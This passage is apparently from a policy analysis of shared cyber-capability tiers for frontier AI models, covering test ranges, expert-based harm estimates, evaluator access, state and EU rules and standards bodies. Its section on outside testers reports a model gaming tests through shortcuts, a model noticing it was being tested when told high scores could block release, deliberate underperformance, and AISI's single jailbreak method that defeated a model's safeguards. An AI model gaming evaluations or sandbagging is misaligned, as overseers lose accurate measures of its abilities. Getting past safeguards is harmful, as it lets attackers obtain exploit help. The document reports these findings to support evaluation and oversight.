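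AISI found that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, stalled well before the end of the attack. But the lowest tier barely changes the paper's harm estimate for an open model. The paper's inputs give about $106 billion a year for a model with Kimi K3's success rate and about $100 billion for one that never finishes TLO.

Later models have moved further up. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that this open-weight successor matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with stronger security than TLO. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, but OpenAI's two Astra models had already solved Zero Energy, the hardest range as of 1 December.

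As a result, the lowest tier no longer separates the leading models. It could still identify which new models from smaller developers need stronger safeguards. For the leading companies' models, that decision would depend on the top tier, where the word "hardened" causes the same problem as in OpenAI's own framework. GPT-6 Astra succeeded against "hardened" targets in OpenAI's tests but not against "fully hardened" ones in Irregular's, and the proposal has no rule for weighing the two results.

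The harm calculation has a related gap because it compares each model with a world without AI. The tenth downloadable model of a given ability therefore gets the same harm estimate as the first. Amazon's framework compares a model with the tools already available, so Amazon could reject this baseline even if it accepted the arithmetic.

### Risk models built from expert estimates

The structure of the harm calculation comes from two companion papers by the research group SaferAI and its collaborators. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Anterola and colleagues cite the second paper under the name of another co-author, Steve Barrett.

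The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative attacks.
2. Break each into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of completing every necessary step, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
4. Choose tests that indicate how capable a model is.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given test task.
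6. Combine the estimates by simulation, to produce a range of possible harm instead of a single figure.

The fifth step relies on expert judgement because nobody has data linking benchmark scores to real losses. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early risk models must rely on it because many AI risks lack precedents, and notes that American nuclear regulators also use expert estimates. It predicts that evaluations and uplift studies will later replace some of this judgement.

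Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated the effects of AI on ransomware attacks against small businesses, discussed the results with the others in a workshop, and then gave a second set of estimates. The workload was heavy because one attack has ten quantities to estimate and each benchmark supplied five tasks, making 50 estimates per round before the researchers shortened the list.

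The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, the disagreement was greatest for the most capable models, which are the ones a threshold is meant to identify.

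Some answers suggest mistakes. One expert gave a figure one third of the starting value for a world without AI help. Another gave the same estimate for every task, however difficult. Experts far from the group's average didn't always express more doubt. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their uncertainty range ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

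Multiplying estimates can make such differences larger. If one expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each double another's, their estimates of total harm differ by a factor of eight, even if they agree about the chance of success.

For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five different experts. In an earlier comparison with the human experts on the ransomware case, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps only because one model wrote all five sets of answers.

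Oddly, current AI appeared to lower the expected harm in two of the nine simulated cases, partly because the model gave narrower uncertainty ranges than the starting values had. The paper recommends against using its figures for decisions. It argues that publishing them is still useful because critics can identify the exact number they dispute, which they can't do with a word like "significant".

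### The Bayesian-network proposal

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, also recommends basing thresholds on estimated risk. It doesn't propose a particular threshold, but it recommends a tool for working one out.

The tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. In a network for phishing, a model's skill at writing personal messages might affect how many recipients respond, which affects how many accounts criminals steal. If a new experiment shows that recipients respond more often than expected, an analyst can change that one estimate and recalculate the rest. Murray and colleagues use the same kind of network to combine their estimates.

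Jackson and colleagues argue that companies' thresholds usually don't specify who would attack whom, or how. They also question older assumptions about skill. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical ability used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. By November, AI was carrying out 80–90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. Such cases make it harder to apply a threshold that specifies a "moderately skilled" attacker.

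Their survey of company thresholds includes a numerical one from Magic, which develops AI for writing code. Magic sets a critical level at which its model cuts an expert's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten. Another part of the threshold is whether a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, but that chance is not quantified.

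The white paper works through phishing as an example, including how defenders can use AI against it. Phishing is a sensible place to start because it is common and produces data. But a company can't use a phishing network to determine whether its model has reached a tier defined by attacks on hardened targets. Two teams could also draw different networks for the same threat, which would add a source of disagreement that a common test avoids.

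### Causes of disagreement

The evidence from software scoring pointed to five causes of disagreement. The common test and the harm estimates deal with different ones.

| Cause | Common test | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined terms | Removed at the lowest tier; "hardened" remains at the top | Numbers replace words, but experts must choose the numbers |
| Missing context | The tester sees the whole attempt | Attackers and victims keep much of the evidence private |
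| Sharp band edges | One completion changes the tier | A range has no edge until someone sets an acceptable level of harm |
| Scorers with a stake in the result | An outside body can run the test | A company can choose favourable inputs, though publishing them would let others object |
| Scales that measure different things | Every model faces the same task | Every model has a result in dollars, if all companies use the same baseline |

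Evaluators are most likely to agree on the lowest tier. Two teams that ran the same number of attempts with the same harness would usually assign a model the same tier, unless the model succeeded only occasionally. The tier's weakness is validity, because completing TLO shows only that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network.

By contrast, harm estimates address what people care about, but nine experts given the same instructions produced widely different estimates. A regulator or industry body could make companies' results match by requiring the same inputs, much as CVSS fixes the weights in its formula, but the results would match even if those inputs were wrong.

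Anterola and colleagues use the harm estimate to explain why a tier matters and the test to decide whether a model has reached it. This is reasonable because an error in the dollar figures can't move a model between tiers. It also means the proposal doesn't show that their common tier matches Google's threshold, because Google hasn't defined how much harm counts as severe.

### Objections to fixed tests

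**Tests become too easy.** Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as warning that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded that trend. At that rate, that length grows almost sixfold in a year, so a range that takes an expert 20 hours would need to be replaced a year later by one that takes about 120 hours.

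Saturation matters less for a minimum than for a ranking, because a model that completes TLO every time has still shown the ability that the lowest tier describes, even if other models have too. But companies also need boundaries above the level that every leading model has reached, and using a new test for each boundary prevents comparison with older models.

**Developers may train models with the test in mind.** A company that wanted to avoid safeguards could train its model to do badly on TLO-like tasks while leaving its other hacking skills intact. It could also build a model that works poorly with the standard harness, which real attackers would replace with a better one.

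Reducing a model's hacking ability can also be a real safety measure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. In tests on its new ranges, AISI still found the model comparable to Mythos 5, a leading closed model from five months before the weights came out. Cutting the data may have prevented an even higher score. Tests on tasks the developer hasn't seen are a good way to distinguish a general loss of ability from training aimed at one test.

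Publishing the tasks makes them less reliable as a test, because a model may complete TLO from memory if its solution is public. For a minimum tier, that mistake errs on the side of caution, since it leads to safeguards the model may not need. It is still unfair to the developer and makes the tier less meaningful. But if the tasks are kept private, others can't repeat the test, and repeatability was one of the reasons for having a common one. Anterola and colleagues note that TLO results have not yet been independently replicated.

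**The estimates ignore the benefits to defenders.** A model that can exploit vulnerabilities can also help people find and fix them. Anterola and colleagues set this benefit to zero, and Murray and colleagues also leave it out of their initial models, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues then test the effect of better defences on the part of the estimate that comes from low-skill attacks:

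| Share of added low-skill harm that defenders prevent | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | $18.25 billion |

They conclude that the harm from a public API would stay far above $1 billion even if defenders prevented all the added harm from low-skill attackers. Nearly all of the remaining $18.25 billion depends on treating TLO's 60% completion rate as the success rate against real companies.

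The test also counts defensive AI only as offsetting harm that AI has added, not as reducing the $500 billion of cybercrime that would exist anyway. If defenders' use of AI prevented about 14% of that baseline, the saving would offset the full $67.9 billion of added harm. Nobody has shown that AI will achieve this, and the harm could come years before the saving.

This objection is much stronger against the dollar estimates than against the tiers. A model's ability to complete an attack doesn't depend on how many defenders also use it. The benefit to defenders matters when a company decides who should have access, and the company can still make that decision when a model reaches a tier that triggers safeguards.

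## Who could check and enforce a common tier

No organization has the job of deciding whether AI models have reached a common cyber tier. Anterola and colleagues intend their proposed minimum to let outsiders compare and audit companies now. Enforcing it would take an oversight body that can inspect developers and impose consequences. Governments already test models and require developers to publish thresholds, but no public rule connects a test result to a tier that all developers share.

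### What an outside tester would need

Suppose inspectors wanted to repeat OpenAI's decision that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. They couldn't do it with the ordinary version, whose safeguards block nearly all requests for exploits. They would need:

- the model with its safeguards off
- OpenAI's harness, including its web access and helper agents
- the private tasks, including the identity and exact settings of the browser and operating system that Astra attacked
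- a full record of each attempt, including anything staff did to help
- the rule for turning results into a verdict, such as how many systems count as "many"

To judge whether Astra was safe to release, they would also need records of how well its safeguards work, such as how often the safeguards block real attacks and how often criminals get access meant for defenders. These records don't affect the tier, but a tier achieves little if nobody checks the safeguards it triggers.

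An inspector who sees only scores can misjudge a model's capability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's tests of GPT-5.4. The model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

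A model could also do badly on purpose. Apollo, another testing organization, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these cases its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, compared with none when Apollo left out the threat. Inspectors would miss such signs if they saw only the answers. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to models' reasoning since GPT-5.

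Choosing a harness is harder, because a common tier has to show what each model can do and also treat every developer alike. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible harness for measuring the most a model can do, and a fixed harness, or a small set of them, for comparing models. A fixed harness is fairer but will understate what some models can do, and tailoring the harness to each model leaves room to argue about who got the better one.

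Inspectors would also have to retest models when their tests change. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, it retested models under the new setup so that their results stayed comparable.

### What the UK and US institutes obtain

AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US have some of this access. The table shows what is public about their cyber tests.

| Requirement | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
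| Model without safeguards | Yes, for leading American models | Yes, in joint tests with AISI |
| Harness | Uses its own; no public sign that it gets developers' internal ones | Little public information |
| Private tasks | Has its own tasks and ranges; no public sign that it gets developers' private ones | Little public information |
| Records of safeguards | Attacks safeguards itself; no public sign that it gets records of real use | Little public information |

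AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards shows what AISI can learn without such records. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious cyber requests, and AISI's experts found a single method that got the model to produce forbidden content for all of them. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that applied the method automatically. The test established that experts could defeat the safeguards, but it did not measure how often anyone does.

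Evaluators also need to test a model before its release, because later tests can't prevent the release. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release.

AISI is better placed to reach its own verdict on a model than to reproduce a developer's. Its own verdict would be enough for a common tier if every developer accepted AISI's tasks and harness. To enforce a developer's existing threshold, AISI would need to see that developer's evidence.

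In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents, but Anthropic doesn't mention them assigning cyber tiers.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses them. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A company with a strict threshold can therefore break the law by doing something that a company with a lenient one may do legally, which gives both a reason to set more lenient thresholds.

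SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly for cyber. The harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a novice carry out a destructive attack could meet Microsoft's High threshold and still fall outside this part of the definition.

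New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and sets no common cyber threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that from January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two laws but adds annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is the first state law to require them. It is unclear how closely the auditors will examine decisions about tiers. If they only check that each company followed its own framework, they could approve two companies that gave equally capable models different labels. They would have to apply one company's threshold to the other's model to discover the difference.

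Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, states OpenAI's support for all three laws and suggests that states could create a national baseline for Congress to adopt. So far, that baseline would require developers to have thresholds but would not specify what they should be. Lehane also endorsed two California bills that had passed the legislature by September. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Such bills could provide qualified inspectors, but they would not provide a standard for those inspectors to apply.

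### The EU code of practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about tiers. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, and Meta declined. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI cited the code when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the second of its two safety documents. The framework sets tiers for the same four risks that the code requires signatories to assess, including cyber offence.

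Under the code, signatories should define measurable tiers for each risk in terms of what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They can use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable. The code also generally requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for signatories that can't find a qualified evaluator.

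The code doesn't specify tier boundaries or a test, so two signatories can use different tiers and both comply. "Measurable" is also open to interpretation, since OpenAI describes its three cyber tiers only in words.

The requirement for an unreached tier may soon matter because Astra has met OpenAI's Critical threshold. If Astra is also in the top legal tier, which is nearly identical to that threshold, OpenAI needs either a fourth tier or another way to decide which risks are acceptable.

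The European Commission has stronger powers than any US state. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could in principle give every model the same cyber test, but it has not published a common tier for that test to measure.

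### Pre-release testing by the US government

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says this is not a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it works like one in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

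The government's criteria are not public, and in early November the administration was refusing to release details, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which cyber abilities lead to a delay, or whether officials treat two equally capable models alike. Under the state laws, thresholds are public but differ from one company to the next.

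### What companies have agreed and what they have proposed

Companies have proposed many shared measures since the summer of 2026 but agreed on few.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A framework with thresholds at each company | Sixteen companies agreed to this in 2024 |
| Published trends in pretraining loss | OpenAI and Anthropic have each published theirs |
| A common scale for jailbreaks | Drafts exist; companies are still defining it |
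| An industry standards body | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are discussing it |
| Common measurements and incident reports | OpenAI has proposed them |
| Common limits on development | OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed them; Anthropic has replied |
| Common cyber tiers | Researchers have proposed them; no developer appears to have adopted them |

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting, with the United States leading the effort. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that CAISI and national industry bodies would run the effort, building on the safety institutes of ten other countries. The standards would cover how much AI research a company has automated, when a person must review it, and how to classify incidents by severity. They would not be licences, and each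 country would decide whether to write them into law. The three areas do not include a cyber capability tier, though the proposal uses capability benchmarks to identify the models it covers.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* directly addresses cyber and recommends that governments strengthen the public institutions that test models before release, support independent assessments, and require developers to secure their systems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the work of the Appia Foundation, which aims to make safety practices compatible across companies and jurisdictions.

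Companies also disagree about what should happen when a model fails an evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares the federal plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published about a week apart. OpenAI's plan doesn't let the evaluator block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one. Even if the two companies agreed on every tier, they could still disagree about whether crossing one should stop a launch.

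The jailbreak scale is the most advanced attempt at a shared cyber rating. Anthropic published a five-level draft, OpenAI was working with industry partners in September to define a common scale, and the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating in November. A common scale would help inspectors compare companies' safeguards, filling one of the gaps in their current records. There are also enough jailbreaks to measure how often several raters agree when scoring the same ones, which is hard to do with a handful of models.

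However, the scale can't fully avoid the problem of capability tiers. The harm from a jailbreak depends on what the model can do, so raters need a way to judge the model's capability before they can rate the jailbreak's severity.

The latest exchange concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to carry out tasks. It can be expressed as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. A lower figure usually means a stronger model. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned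 that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for limits.

Loss would be a poor basis for a cyber tier in particular. As Kaplan explains, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking skill. Loss does have the advantage that companies can measure it without arguing over words such as "hardened", but they would still have to measure it on the same text for the figures to be comparable.

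### How CVSS is governed

AI developers have no equivalent of FIRST, which has managed CVSS since 2005. A US government advisory council commissioned the first version and then chose FIRST to maintain it. A working group of volunteers from companies, governments and universities revises the definitions and invites public comment on new versions. Anyone may use the system for free, but FIRST requires users who publish a score to also publish the answers used to calculate it.

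| Job | CVSS | AI cyber tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Write and revise the definitions | FIRST | Each developer, for its own tiers |
| Rate each case | Mostly the organization that reports the flaw | The developer |
| Give a second rating | The NVD, routinely until April 2026 | Nobody, as far as is public |
| Attach consequences | The card industry and government agencies, among others | The developer, with laws that enforce its own framework |

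FIRST, the independent body that maintains the CVSS definitions for scoring software vulnerabilities, doesn't check or correct scores, and scorers continued to disagree under its definitions. The NVD's second scores revealed the disagreement but didn't resolve it. An independent body for AI tiers would probably have the same problem if it only maintained the definitions. It would do better if it also ran the tests, because each developer would then not have to interpret the definitions itself.

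FIRST got every scorer to answer the same questions, which AI developers have not achieved. This let researchers find out where scorers disagree, and let FIRST rewrite or drop the worst questions in version 4.0.

### The case against a mandatory tier

Secrecy is a serious obstacle. A developer can't safely name a browser that its model has just broken into, and test tasks lose their value once their solutions are public. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns automated research, METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence.

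A public inspector could work in the same way, but outsiders would have to trust the inspector's judgement, as they now do the developer's. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents if they justify the removal and keep the originals for five years. An inspector with the right powers could at least read those originals.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for running tests. The 12 runs by Astra's successor on the Zero Energy range cost about $2,000 in model use. Replacing tests is harder, because that range took five months to build and AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every five months. A permanent inspectorate would need enough skilled staff to keep replacing its tests.

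Whoever checks a common tier would need funding. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the idea for the body came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wants it to regulate the industry from within, like the self-regulatory body that oversees US stockbrokers. Hassabis expects it to need substantial funding, mostly from industry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A body that depends on the largest developers for money could set tests that suit their models, or impose costs that only they can afford.

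The strongest objection is that a law could lock in a poor measure. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations aren't mature enough for how regulators want to use them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, for the risk of losing control of AI, talk of auditing is premature until companies make standardized claims that an auditor could prove false. Claims about cyber capability are easier to test, because an attempt to take over a test network has a clear outcome.

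SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As training methods improve, developers could build a model that is good at hacking with fewer operations than that, and some of the law's duties would not apply to it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

Legislators could name a body to choose the tests and require regular reviews, rather than write a test into law. That would give the body a great deal of discretion, which can be hard to check, as the secrecy around the US government's testing shows. Requiring the body to publish its criteria, or at least the reasons for each decision, would reduce the problem.

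A mandatory tier might also miss some of the models it is meant to cover. Lehane wants federal safety rules to apply only to the handful of well-resourced companies with the most capable models, which would spare small developers far from the frontier. But Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model on AISI's new ranges five months after the closed model came out. American inspectors would have little power over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights from abroad. Where they did have power, they would still have to test the model before publication, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.
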